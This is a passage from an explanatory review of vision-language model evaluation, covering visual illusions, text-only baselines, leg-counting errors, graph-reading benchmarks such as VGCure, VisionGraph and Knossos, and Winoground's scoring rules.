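R = |A(original illusion) − A(altered illusion)| / |A(original control) − A(altered control)|

(They add 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

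| Accuracy in % | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |

GPT-5's 4.45% accuracy is far below guessing, so it was biased towards the textbook answer. But it also got nearly half of the altered controls wrong, and those contain no illusion to recall. Some of its errors therefore came from difficulty telling unequal things apart, or from a habit of answering "the same" when a difference is small.

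Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-5's errors to memory, those of Claude Opus 4.1 to competition between memory and vision, and those of the Qwen models to weak vision. The comparison between pictures supports these conclusions better than R does. R can be low because a model resists illusions or because it did too badly on the originals to fall much further, as with the smallest Qwen model. GPT-5's accuracy on the altered controls also fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration became stronger. This is hard to reconcile with the controls being a simple measure of vision, since a larger difference should be easier to see.

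On illusions of size, telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on altered pictures by 63.97 points but lowered it on the originals by 84.30. The researchers take the gain as a sign that the model can see the difference once it stops relying on memory. But the loss suggests that the instruction mostly switched the model's default answer from "same" to "different", since a model that had begun to compare the discs should have done well on both kinds of picture. Three smaller Qwen models did improve on both, by 2 to 26 points on the originals and 2 to 13 on the altered ones.

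### Passing a visual test without looking closely

A model that answers from expectation gets ordinary pictures right but unusual ones wrong. Most benchmark pictures are ordinary, so its score can be misleading. In VLMBias, the models that missed the fifth leg scored 100% on the unaltered animals, which they could have done without counting legs.

The usual check is the text-only baseline. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the SABRE team, applied it to seven open models. Without a picture, accuracy fell to roughly chance on two sets of yes-or-no questions: 50–57% on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a photograph, and 50–56% on MME, which is broader. On A-OKVQA, which tests everyday knowledge and normally offers four options per question, accuracy without a picture was 38–51%, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

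POPE therefore passes the check, because models do need the picture, though not much of it. With three-quarters of each photograph blacked out, they still scored 76–81%, down from 94–98%. When the researchers blacked out exactly the object in question, the models still said it was there in 67–94% of cases. This is partly reasonable, since the outline and surroundings can identify the missing object, as with a glove-shaped gap at the end of an arm. Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a fairer test, and six models still reported the original object in 27–63% of cases.

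The models often relied on the rest of the scene. A high score on POPE therefore shows that a model gets the gist of an ordinary photograph, but it is much weaker evidence that the model examined the object it was asked about. The score is also a poor predictor of failures on tasks such as counting legs, where the gist suggests the wrong answer.

Other benchmarks fail even the text-only check. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four frontier models on six well-known benchmarks without the pictures and videos, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the college-level questions in MMMU-Pro correctly without the pictures and 76% with them, even though MMMU-Pro was designed to exclude questions that text-only models could solve. In the most extreme case, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the questions and answers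 of a chest X-ray benchmark. It ranked first on the benchmark's held-out questions and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

The 70–80% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it includes correct answers that a model would get by chance. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with the picture and 50% by guessing without it keeps 62.5% of its accuracy. The difference between the scores with and without the picture is a more useful measure, and for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro it is 28 points.

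Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture. This cut three benchmarks by about three-quarters. On one of them, the microscopy test MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The procedure discards questions that a model guessed correctly by luck as well as those whose text gives away the answer. Even if the text held no clues, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right in 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of cases. Like SABRE's filter, the procedure also leaves the questions on which the models' initial guess is wrong. The researchers accept that the remaining scores are only relative, and do not claim that models never use images. Caption-matching tests face a similar problem when one caption is the more plausible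 sentence.

### Did the model miss the leg, or was it overruled?

Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder picks up the extra leg and the language model overrides it. The familiar answer alone cannot show this. A model that could not make out the legs at all ought to answer "four", because nearly every dog has four. A little probability theory makes the problem clearer:

log [P(5 | picture) / P(4 | picture)] = log [P(picture | 5) / P(picture | 4)] + log [P(5) / P(4)]

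The left side determines which of the two answers the model gives. The first term on the right is the evidence in the picture, and the second is the model's prior expectation. If the model has missed the leg, the evidence term is zero. If the evidence favours five legs by 20 to 1 but the prior favours four by 1,000 to 1, the model has seen the leg and still answers "four". Real models need not calculate this way, but the equation suggests that an experimenter should add the leg and check whether the model's preference moves towards "five", even if its answer stays the same.

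*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) applies this kind of measure to eleven open models, subtracting each model's internal score for the expected answer from its score for the answer that the picture supports. Lan and colleagues measured the corresponding preference for "yes" over "no" on POPE. This preference weakened when they masked or replaced the object, but in many cases not enough to change the answer from "yes" to "no".

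Several other results suggest that the information was available to the models. Molmo, an open model that can count by pointing at each item, pointed more often when prompted with "Count the legs" instead of "How many legs". Across VLMBias, the more direct wording raised the average accuracy of two Molmo models from 29% to 45%. The pictures were the same, so these models could extract more information than they first used. The tiny Moondream-2B, whose counting function must locate every item, got 74% of the animals right. Vo and colleagues also trained a linear probe that could tell four legs from five in a small model's image vectors, although that alone does not show how the model uses them.

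Other results suggest that the errors are only partly due to expectation overruling what the model sees. The researchers showed o4-mini an example of a five-legged animal and warned it that the next one had an unusual number of legs. The share of familiar answers dropped from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, so most of its answers were now neither the familiar number nor the right one. GPT-4.1 reached 61% accuracy with the same help, but it could have copied "five" from the example, and five is the right answer for 68 of the 91 animals.

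Removing the backgrounds gave a similar result across the whole test. Familiar answers fell by 41 points, but right answers rose by only 21, so other wrong answers replaced about half of the lost familiar ones. Cropping an animal to its legs also makes them larger and clearer, so the improvement may come partly from the legs being easier to see.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) runs a cleaner experiment using colour. It shows a model pictures such as a blue strawberry and asks either what colour the strawberry is here or what colour strawberries usually are. It analyses only the cases in which the model answers both questions correctly, which ensures that the model has both the visual information and the prior knowledge. The results can therefore show how the two compete, but not how often models miss a visual detail. A blue strawberry is also much easier to notice than a fifth leg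 on an animal.

For the leg, a convincing test would run three checks on the same model. The first is whether its preference for "five" grows when the leg appears, and the second is whether it can count equally thin posts under an unfamiliar object. The third would weaken the model's expectation without hinting at the answer, by showing three-legged and five-legged animals in equal numbers. If the model had detected the legs but its expectation had overridden them, it should then give the right count for both kinds of animal. If it had missed the legs, its answers should scatter or settle on a new number.

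## Reading graphs drawn as nodes and edges

A graph is a set of nodes, with edges that join some pairs of them. A node-link diagram shows the nodes as dots or circles and the edges as lines. A model may answer that a five-legged dog in a picture has four legs because dogs usually do. Graph drawings mostly avoid this problem, since general knowledge can't suggest which nodes an edge joins if they have names like E1 and E2. A list of the edges also describes the same graph exactly in text. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same question with the picture or with the list, which they can rarely do with a photograph.

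### Two jobs in one question

Take a small example. Nodes A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a square, clockwise from the top left, and E sits to the right of C. Lines run along the top and bottom of the square, along both diagonals, and from C to E. The edge list is:

A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D, C–E

The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet there, so C has degree 3 and E has degree 1. A path is a route along edges. The shortest path from B to E has three edges, either through A and C or through D and C. B and C are next to each other in the drawing, but no edge joins them.

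To find that path, a model has to recover the edges from the picture and then compute an answer from them. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) call these steps perception and inference in their survey, *When Vision Meets Graphs*. They add that a model doesn't have to write out every edge, as long as it has the ones the question requires. BlindTest's subway maps also required both steps, which is one reason scores on them were hard to interpret.

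The diagonals cross in the middle of the square, and a model could follow the wrong line after the crossing and report A–D and B–C instead of A–C and B–D. The number of nodes, the number of edges and the degree of every node would still be right, but the model would find a path from B to E with only two edges.

Two common ways of scoring treat this mistake very differently. Exact match gives it zero, because the list is wrong. The F1 score gives partial credit. If P is the share of reported edges that are real and R the share of real edges that the model reported, then

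F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Three of the five reported edges are real and three of the five real edges appear, so P, R and F1 are all 60%.

Exact match becomes much harder as graphs grow. If a model reads each edge correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it gets a whole 12-edge graph right with probability 0.95¹², or 54%. At 0.99 per edge, the probability is 89%. With 21 edges, these probabilities fall to 34% and 81%. Invented edges would lower them further. Real errors are not independent, since one mistake at a crossing can make the model misread two edges. If errors cluster in a few difficult drawings, the model will read more of the others entirely correctly than this calculation suggests.

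### What VGCure measured

Early tests of graph reading used problems such as finding shortest paths, which require several skills at once. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Large Vision-Language Models for Fundamental Visual Graph Understanding*, introduced VGCure to test basic skills. It has 223,646 questions about 6,400 graphs. Five of its ten graph types come from random generators, and the rest come from real data such as flight routes and molecules. The researchers replaced all names with labels like E1 for nodes and R1 for edges, and limited the synthetic graphs to 7 to 15 nodes.

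Five of the twelve kinds of question are about basic structure, such as the number of edges or the neighbours of a node. The other seven require two steps, as in "What is the relation from the entity that is R5 of E3 to E2?" All twelve appear as true-or-false statements, and ten also appear as open questions, which makes 22 tasks.

Zhu and colleagues tested 13 open models, most with around 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini on a smaller sample. These are the results of four of the stronger models on open questions:

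| Task (score in %) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2-VL | InternVL2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the nodes (accuracy) | 89.2 | 97.8 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Count the edges (accuracy) | 15.4 | 16.4 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Give a node's degree (accuracy) | 56.4 | 48.1 | 50.8 | 35.6 |
| List a node's neighbours (F1) | 30.8 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| Name a relation two steps away (F1) | 8.6 | 12.7 | 10.6 | 14.1 |
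| List the paths between two nodes (F1) | 42.6 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 20.8 |

Qwen2-VL counted nodes almost perfectly but got the number of edges wrong five times out of six, and no other model counted edges more accurately. Scores were generally highest on the molecules, which average fewer than five edges, and lower on the densest random graphs, which average 21.

The true-or-false questions are less informative. Three models scored exactly 50% on eleven of the twelve kinds, which a model would also score by always giving the same answer. Asking whether a path exists is also too easy a test. Two models both scored 95.59% on it but almost never listed the right paths, so they probably always answered "yes".

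VGCure also made its tasks harder by instructing the model to answer nearly all open questions directly, without reasoning. For example, the model had to give the number of edges without listing them first. The question about paths had no such instruction, which may help explain why GPT-4o-mini did relatively well on it.

Zhu and colleagues sorted a set of errors by Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 into six types. Of these errors, 54% were mistakes about how nodes were related, and another 17% were descriptions of structure that was not in the graph.

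### The same graph as text

To find out whether poor vision caused the failures, Zhu and colleagues converted the pictures in 1,000 samples of each task into text, writing each edge as a triple of a node, an edge label and another node. They gave these triples to the language models underlying the vision-language models. They left out the path task because the language models followed its instructions poorly.

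The vision-language models did worse with pictures than the language models did with text, and the gap was widest for counting edges. But the language models' accuracy also stayed below 45%. If the language models' scores approximate what a system could do after reading a picture perfectly, then a system with better vision alone would still have been wrong more than half the time.

The comparison can't hold for every task, because Qwen2-VL counted the nodes in pictures with 97.8% accuracy, more than twice the limit for text. Either the text scores are averages over several tasks or counting nodes is an exception. An exception would make sense, because each node appears once in a drawing, while its name appears in the triples once for every edge it has. The language models also had to answer without reasoning, so they might have scored higher if they had been allowed to reason.

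Newer results separate the two jobs more clearly. *Visual Graph Reasoning via Knowledge Compilation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on GVLQA, a set of seven graph-theory tasks. The models were tested with the picture alone and with the picture plus a list of each node's neighbours. Some models answered directly, while others wrote a program to compute the answer.

| Accuracy on GVLQA in % | Picture only | Picture and list |
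|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, direct answer | 53.6 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with a program | 51.2 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct answer | 32.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with a program | 31.2 | 82.1 |

The list of edges did not help models that answered directly, and the program did not help models that had only the picture, but accuracy rose sharply when models had both. A program computes the wrong answer if its list of edges is wrong, and a correct list is of little use to a model that does not work through it. GPT-5.2's direct answers averaged about 130 tokens across the benchmarks, so it probably did little written reasoning. The table therefore shows that, under these conditions, the models needed help with both reading the edges and computing the answer. It does not show to what extent longer reasoning could have replaced the program.

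*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) removed the need to trace lines by putting each edge on its own card, labeled with its two endpoints and its weight. Four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters read all 16,000 cards correctly when shown one card at a time. They were then shown a grid of cards and asked to find the lowest-weight path between two nodes. They were right at least 94% of the time with four cards, but only 13% to 43% of the time with sixteen, although the correct path always had three edges.

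When the same facts were presented as text, Gemma-3-12B's score on sixteen edges rose from 41% to 71%, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B's fell from 39% to 28%. A model that can read single cards may not be able to read a full grid, but Dai and colleagues found the same gap in a stricter test that showed the whole grid and asked about individual edges. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in using many facts together, at least for small models.

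### Missed nodes and misplaced edges

According to Zhao and colleagues, models with no special training on graphs fail mainly at perception. They base this on VisionGraph, a 2024 benchmark on which models often missed nodes or attached edges to the wrong endpoints. They argue that many apparent reasoning errors start as perception errors, since one wrong endpoint can invalidate every later step.

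Newer models have largely stopped missing nodes in such drawings, but they still misplace edges. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and 2026 on two of VisionGraph's tasks. One is to count the nodes, and the other is to list every edge, with no credit for a partly correct list.

| Accuracy on VisionGraph in % | Number of nodes | Complete edge list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 18.0 |
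| GPT-5.2 | 91.7 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2, with a program | 86.3 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with a program | 79.1 | 23.0 |

Gemini could have scored only 18% and still read most edges correctly. By the earlier calculation, a model that reads each edge correctly 87% of the time gets a 12-edge graph entirely right in about 18% of cases.

The last two rows suggest that the models can extract more from a picture than their direct answers show. Without further training, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered the full list 33 times as often when it had to write the graph into a program. For GPT-5.2, the method included a separate step for describing the graph.

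*Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) reports newer scores. Its test, Knossos, has 1,200 program-drawn diagrams, including food webs, circuits and route maps. The full collection, which also has training diagrams, averages about 13 nodes and 23 edges per diagram. Claude Opus 5 had an F1 of 97.4% on finding nodes, and GPT-5.6 had 96.8%. On edges, GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 81.1%, compared with 54.7% for Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model without extra training.

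The edge score may partly reflect mistakes about nodes, because an edge counts only if both its ends match the right nodes. *TopoAgent* (2026) tests for this by giving models the correct nodes and scoring only the edges. With the nodes supplied, GPT-4o's F1 on edges rose from 32.8% to 49.5% on one group of diagrams and from 53.5% to 64.0% on another, but this older model still made many mistakes on the edges.

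### How far training repairs the reading

The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports that fine-tuning models on VisionGraph substantially improved their recognition of nodes and edges. How much training helps depends on what it rewards and which drawings researchers use to test the models.

Zhu and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method, MCDGraph, that needs no human labels. It trains a model on three tasks:

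- filling in a hidden node or edge label, with the graph's triples supplied as text;
- deciding whether two drawings show one graph in different layouts or two graphs in similar layouts;
- describing a graph by its number of nodes, its number of edges and the names of its nodes.

The experiment used 20,000 examples and graphs that were not in VGCure. InternVL2's accuracy at counting edges rose from 9.8% to 40.5%, and Qwen2-VL's from 16.4% to 25.9%. Qwen2-VL also improved from 48.1% to 60.9% on node degrees. Both models got slightly worse at listing paths.

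The gain in counting edges is weak evidence of better vision, because the third training task was to count edges. When the researchers left this task out, Qwen2-VL's score for edges fell to 13.3%, below where it had started, and its score for nodes fell to 2.0%. But the model still reached 57.8% on degrees and improved its lists of neighbours. Neither was a training task, so these gains are better evidence that the model had learned to read connections.

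On three problems from VisionGraph, the benefits were small. Qwen2-VL rose from 1.72% to 5.17% on maximum flow, the most that can pass through a network from one node to another. Those percentages would match one and three correct answers out of 58. When Wang and colleagues applied MCDGraph to the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, its score for complete edge lists rose only from 0.7% to 5.4%.

Their own method, VGCompiler, did far better. It trains Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning to write a program in two parts, one that recovers the graph and one that computes the answer. The reward is

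r = E · V · (C + C · O) − 1

E is 1 if the program runs and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 if it produces a valid graph and 0 otherwise. C measures how faithfully the program recovered the graph, as an average of F1 scores, and O measures how good the answer is. Because C multiplies O, a program that misreads the graph but gets a good answer by luck scores low. With a perfect answer, a program scores −0.2 if C = 0.4 and 1 if its graph is also perfect.

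After training, the model recovered the complete edge list in 77.8% of VisionGraph's pictures, compared with 18.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model had trained on the three benchmarks used in the main comparison and Gemini had not, so the result shows how much training can help but doesn't establish that the model reads graphs better in general. Without further training, it also correctly answered 90% of questions about metro maps, 64% about delivery plans and 70% about computer networks, compared with 48%, 34% and 46% for Gemini.

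Guo and colleagues found a clearer limit with Ariadne, a method that lists the nodes first and then has the model list the edges leaving about three nodes at a time, to avoid one long list. Training on 18,000 Knossos diagrams with this method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 on edges from 46.1% to 91.6%, ten points above GPT-5.6. On real-world diagrams, the same model improved from 44.1% to 68.6% in one group but only from 49.8% to 53.2% in the other. Without this training, Claude Opus 5 reached 81.2% in the first group and GPT-5.6 reached 68.7% in the second. Much of what Qwen3-VL-8B had learned therefore applied only to drawings like those in Knossos. Splitting the task into stages lowered GPT-5.6's score.

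### The same graph in another drawing

A model that reads a graph should give the same answer however someone draws it, because the positions and colours of the nodes are not part of the graph.

*VisGraphVar* (Chacón Sartori, Blum and Bistaffa, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 990 pictures of graphs and seven tasks, from counting to finding shortest paths. It varied the drawing style most in the counting task, using seven layouts, with and without labels, arrows and different colours.

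Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 67% and 79% on six of the layouts and 49% on the seventh, the spectral layout. All the other models also did worse on spectral drawings. The researchers suggest that the overall shape of these drawings distracts Claude from counting. A simpler explanation is that a spectral layout places nodes with similar connections close together, where they can hide one another and the edges between them. In one spectral drawing with 10 nodes and 20 edges, Claude reported 9 nodes and 14 edges.

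These scores measure how close the counts were, not how often they were right. Every drawing had ten nodes, and the formula gives a node score of zero when the average error is one node, so the large drop might come from small mistakes.

Labels helped every model, and they helped GPT-4o most, by about nine points. GPT-4o reported 10 nodes and 18 edges for a labelled graph with 10 nodes and 16 edges, and 9 nodes and 23 edges for a similar graph without labels. Chacón Sartori and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included too few unlabelled graphs. Labels may also help by giving the model a distinct name for each node to count, as words in the cells helped models count rows in BlindTest's grids.

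Wang and colleagues tested whether changing a graph's style affects how well a model reads the graph or how well it reasons about it. They redrew graphs with different nodes, lines and layouts and asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether one node could be reached from another. Both the model's accuracy and the quality of the edges it recovered varied with the style. Its accuracy was more stable when it was also given the complete list of neighbours. Since the graph and the question stayed the same, this suggests that perception is the main problem.

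Comparing two drawings is a stricter test. Two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be paired so that an edge joins two nodes in one graph exactly when an edge joins their partners in the other. The misread version of the five-node example is isomorphic to the original, because swapping the names A and B turns one into the other. VisGraphVar would still count them as different, because it treats two graphs as a match only if the same named nodes have the same connections.

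In VisGraphVar, Pixtral-12B answered "no" every time it was asked whether two graphs matched, so it was right only on the half of the pairs that didn't match. In the paper's example, it rejected a matching pair because the colours and lines looked different.

Visual Graph Arena (Babaiee et al., 2025) tests whether models can recognize isomorphic graphs drawn in different layouts. Zhao and colleagues report that people did better than the models, and take this as a sign that models have trouble learning a graph's structure independently of its layout. But they criticize the benchmark for its sparse, simple drawings, which may make models fail to perceive the graphs correctly before they can compare them.

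Tests of whether two drawn graphs match can be too easy. *IsoBench* (2024) gives both graphs in every pair the same number of nodes and edges, so counting them can't reveal the answer. But a difference in the nodes' degrees is still enough to rule out a match. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are harder to tell apart this way, since both have six nodes and six edges, and every node has degree 2.

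Automatic layouts can also reveal the answer. *HyperGVL* (2026) tests models on hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. The models recognized isomorphism better than the researchers expected. The researchers found that the automatic layouts often made isomorphic hypergraphs look strikingly similar, so a model could succeed by comparing overall shapes without tracing any edges.

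### Harder questions and larger graphs

In *GraphVerse*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) set out to test reasoning that a model can't do by first turning the picture into text. They drew parts of real networks and edited the pictures. Some edits flip or swap tiles of the image, so the model has to reassemble the drawing. Other tasks split a graph across two images, restrict the question to a cluster of one colour, or ask the model to imagine recolouring every node to the left of a given one.

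The eleven tasks range from finding shared neighbours to finding the largest structure that two graphs have in common. Averaged over all tasks, people scored 86%, Gemini 3 Pro 55% and GPT-5.2 46%. People scored 100% on both finding cycles and finding shortest distances, while Gemini scored 94% on cycles and 65% on shortest distances. On the largest common structure, Gemini scored 6% and people scored 84%.

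Sun and colleagues also score the steps that a model writes down. GPT-5.1 extracts the key steps and checks them against a text description of the true graph. The combined score is

0.7 × (share of correct steps) + 0.3 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

QVQ-72B never found the largest group of nodes that are all joined to one another, yet its combined score on this task was 47.1%, which implies that about two-thirds of its steps were correct. As with the edges in the earlier calculation, a model can get many steps right without ever getting the whole answer right.

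Sun and colleagues then sorted the errors of three models by hand into perception, visual reasoning and text-based reasoning. Visual reasoning accounted for about half of the errors on average. Perception errors made up a smaller share in the stronger models, so the researchers conclude that perception is no longer the main bottleneck for frontier models. This conclusion is less firm than it sounds because their edits were designed to require visual reasoning, which would make such errors more common than in ordinary diagrams. The sorting also relies on what the models wrote, and a false statement about an edge could come from misreading the picture or from losing track of the edge later.

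The poor edge scores on Knossos and VisionGraph, which use unedited drawings, are a better guide to how well models perceive graphs. GraphVerse's results also suggest that models have trouble describing a graph in words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the shared neighbours in 42% of cases when it worked from GPT-5.2's descriptions of the pictures, while GPT-5.2 found them in 87% when it worked from the pictures directly. Letting GPT-5.2 write programs raised its average over all tasks by only six points, which fits the GVLQA result that a program helps little without a correct edge list.

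The graphs discussed so far are all small. *See or Say Graphs* (Han, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Grena, a benchmark with graphs of 50 to 2,050 nodes. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each of 2,050 nodes would have a square about 22 pixels wide, roughly one and a half times the width of a typical image patch, and the edges would have to fit in the same space.

Grena reports separate scores for simple properties, such as the number of nodes, and for complex local questions, such as shortest paths. Both kinds of question require perception and reasoning, so the scores do not cleanly separate the two. The best baseline that combined a picture with text scored 18% on simple questions and 14% on complex ones.

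The researchers' own system, GraphVista, scored 94% on simple questions and 39% on complex ones. It starts with the graph as data rather than a huge drawing, looks up simple properties in text, and draws only the neighbourhood that a complex question concerns. The 94% therefore reflects text lookup rather than vision. The complex questions are more informative about vision, because Han and colleagues also tried replacing the small drawings with text descriptions. InternVL3-9B then fell from 36% to 22%, and a trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 39% to 34%. A small drawing of just the relevant nodes can evidently be easier to use than a description of them, even though the models tested on VGCure did worse with pictures than language models did with text.

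## Winoground and captions with the same words in a different order

A model can find every node in a drawn graph and still attach the edges to the wrong nodes. Similarly, it can recognize a lightbulb and some plants in a photograph but not which surrounds the other. Getting this right takes compositional understanding, the ability to work out what a phrase means from its words and how they combine. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used test of this ability.

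### Two pictures and two captions

One Winoground item has two photographs and the captions "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each caption fits a different photograph. Because the captions contain the same words, a model that ignores word order would give them equal scores for either photograph.

Four experts wrote the captions and picked the photographs from Getty Images. The test has 400 items, with 800 photographs and 800 captions in all. In 141 items, the captions swap the things they mention, as in the lightbulb item. In 233, they swap words that describe relations or properties, such as verbs, prepositions and adjectives, and in 26 they swap both.

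### Three scores from four numbers

For each item, the model gives every combination of a caption C and an image I a score s(C, I) for how well they match. Caption 0 belongs with image 0 and caption 1 with image 1. An item passes the text score if the model prefers the right caption for both images:

s(C0, I0) > s(C1, I0) and s(C1, I1) > s(C0, I1)

It passes the image score if the model prefers the right image for both captions:

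s(C0, I0) > s(C0, I1) and s(C1, I1) > s(C1, I0)

It passes the group score if all four inequalities hold. A model's text, image and group scores are the percentages of items that pass.

With random numbers, each inequality holds half the time. The two inequalities in the text score use different numbers, so chance is 25%, and the same is true of the image score. To pass the group score, the two correct combinations must have the two highest numbers of the four. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to rank highest, so chance is one in six, or 16.7%.

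Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Image 0 | Image 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 0 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Caption 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

For image 0, the model scores the wrong caption higher than the right one (0.33 against 0.31), so the item fails the text score. For caption 1, it scores the wrong image higher (0.33 against 0.29), so the item also fails the image score and therefore the group score. Yet the two correct pairings have a higher total (0.60) than the two wrong ones (0.57).

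### Below chance in 2022

Thrush and colleagues tested CLIP and a range of other models that could score how well an image and a caption match. Every one of them was below chance on the image and group scores. These are some of the better-known or stronger ones:

| Score in % | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
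| FLAVA (matching version) | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| LXMERT | 19.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The worked example helps explain how a model can do worse than random numbers. Caption 1 averages 0.035 more than caption 0 across the two images, and image 0 averages 0.055 more than image 1 across the two captions. These differences reflect a general preference for one caption and one image. The right combinations average only 0.015 more than the wrong ones. An item passes the text score only if the right combinations' lead is larger than the gap between the captions, and the image score only if it is larger than the gap between the images. With random numbers, all three differences are about equally large. If a model's caption and image gaps are usually larger than the difference between right and wrong combinations, it can fall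 below chance even though the right combinations average higher on most items.

Some of the original results fit this explanation. When both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background, most models had a group score of zero. Thrush and colleagues take this to mean that the models always chose one image regardless of the caption, or one caption regardless of the image.

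The human scores come from crowdworkers, who saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. At least ten people judged each combination, and its score was the share who said yes. The task was harder because they couldn't compare the two images or the two captions. All ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both of its images, although the experts had meant it for only one. Thrush and colleagues expect that people would have scored substantially higher if they had seen both images and both captions together.

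### Does the group score ask too much?

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score understates what models know. They propose a different score, GroupMatch, which compares the totals of the two possible pairings. An item passes if

s(C0, I0) + s(C1, I1) > s(C0, I1) + s(C1, I0)

The worked example passes this test, since 0.60 is more than 0.57. A general tendency to score some captions or images higher no longer affects the result, because each total includes every caption and every image once. But with only two possible pairings, the chance of passing by random guessing rises from 16.7% to 50%.

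| Winoground score in % | Group score | GroupMatch | GroupMatch after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.3 | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.3 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8 | 91.4 | not tested |

With 400 items, CLIP's 60% on the new score is four standard errors above chance, so its similarity scores contain some information about the right pairing, which the old score hid. But most of the jump from 7% to 60% comes from the easier test. A model that could identify the right pairing in a fifth of the items and chose at random in the rest would also score 60%. By the same calculation, the fraction would be about a third for SigLIP-B16 and about 83% for GPT-4.1. The older dual encoders still look weak, but no longer worse than chance.

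GroupMatch better measures whether a model's scores contain the information needed to pair the images and captions correctly. The group score is closer to ordinary use, where nothing marks two images and two captions as a set. In the worked example, a search for caption 1 would wrongly return image 0, even though the correct pairing has the higher total.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang also describe GPT-4.1's 91.4% as the first result above the human score of 85.5%. This is unfair to people, because it compares their group score with GPT-4.1's GroupMatch score. Any item that passes the group score also passes GroupMatch, so people would get at least 85.5% on GroupMatch and possibly more than 91.4%.

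### What the adaptation step assumes

Fine-tuning can turn GroupMatch results into ordinary group scores. For each item, the model chooses the pairing with the higher total score, and is then trained on its own choices until its four image-caption scores agree with them. Items it paired correctly then count as correct under the group score. The training adds no information about which pairing is right, so it also reinforces wrong choices.

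The full method, Test-Time Matching, is meant to improve the model's choices. It starts with the items on which the two totals differ most, usually 15–30% of the test, and fine-tunes the model on the pairings it chose for them. The updated model then chooses again for every item, and a smaller difference is enough for an item to be included in the next round of fine-tuning. After ten rounds, SigLIP-B16 had gained 5.5 points.

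The method does not use the correct answers, but it requires all the images and captions in advance, grouped into items, and it assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one image. Someone checking a single caption against a single photograph has none of this information.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang also removed the grouping, so that SigLIP-B16 had to match all 800 images with all 800 captions at once. It matched 44.4% correctly, and 46.8% after adaptation. These scores are far above chance (about one in 800), but they are weak evidence that the model uses word order, since a model that always found the right item and then guessed between its two captions would get about 50%.

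### What else the items require

Winoground was meant to test composition, but many of its items are hard for other reasons. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, went through all 400 and tagged the following difficulties, with some items getting more than one tag:

| Tag | Items | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The item needs common sense or outside knowledge, such as that "chaud" is French for "hot" |
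| Unusual image | 56 | At least one image is unrealistic or very unusual |
| Unusual text | 50 | A caption is awkward or ungrammatical, such as "the water rests below the sail" |
| Ambiguous | 46 | Taken alone, a caption fits both images or does not quite fit either |
| Visually difficult | 38 | A necessary detail is small, blurred or hard to see, such as a person's eye colour |
| Not compositional | 30 | The swapped words change their meaning, as in an idiom or a compound like "banana split" |
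| No tag | 171 | None of the above |

CLIP got an image score and a group score of zero on the visually difficult items, perhaps only because its input images were too small to show the details.

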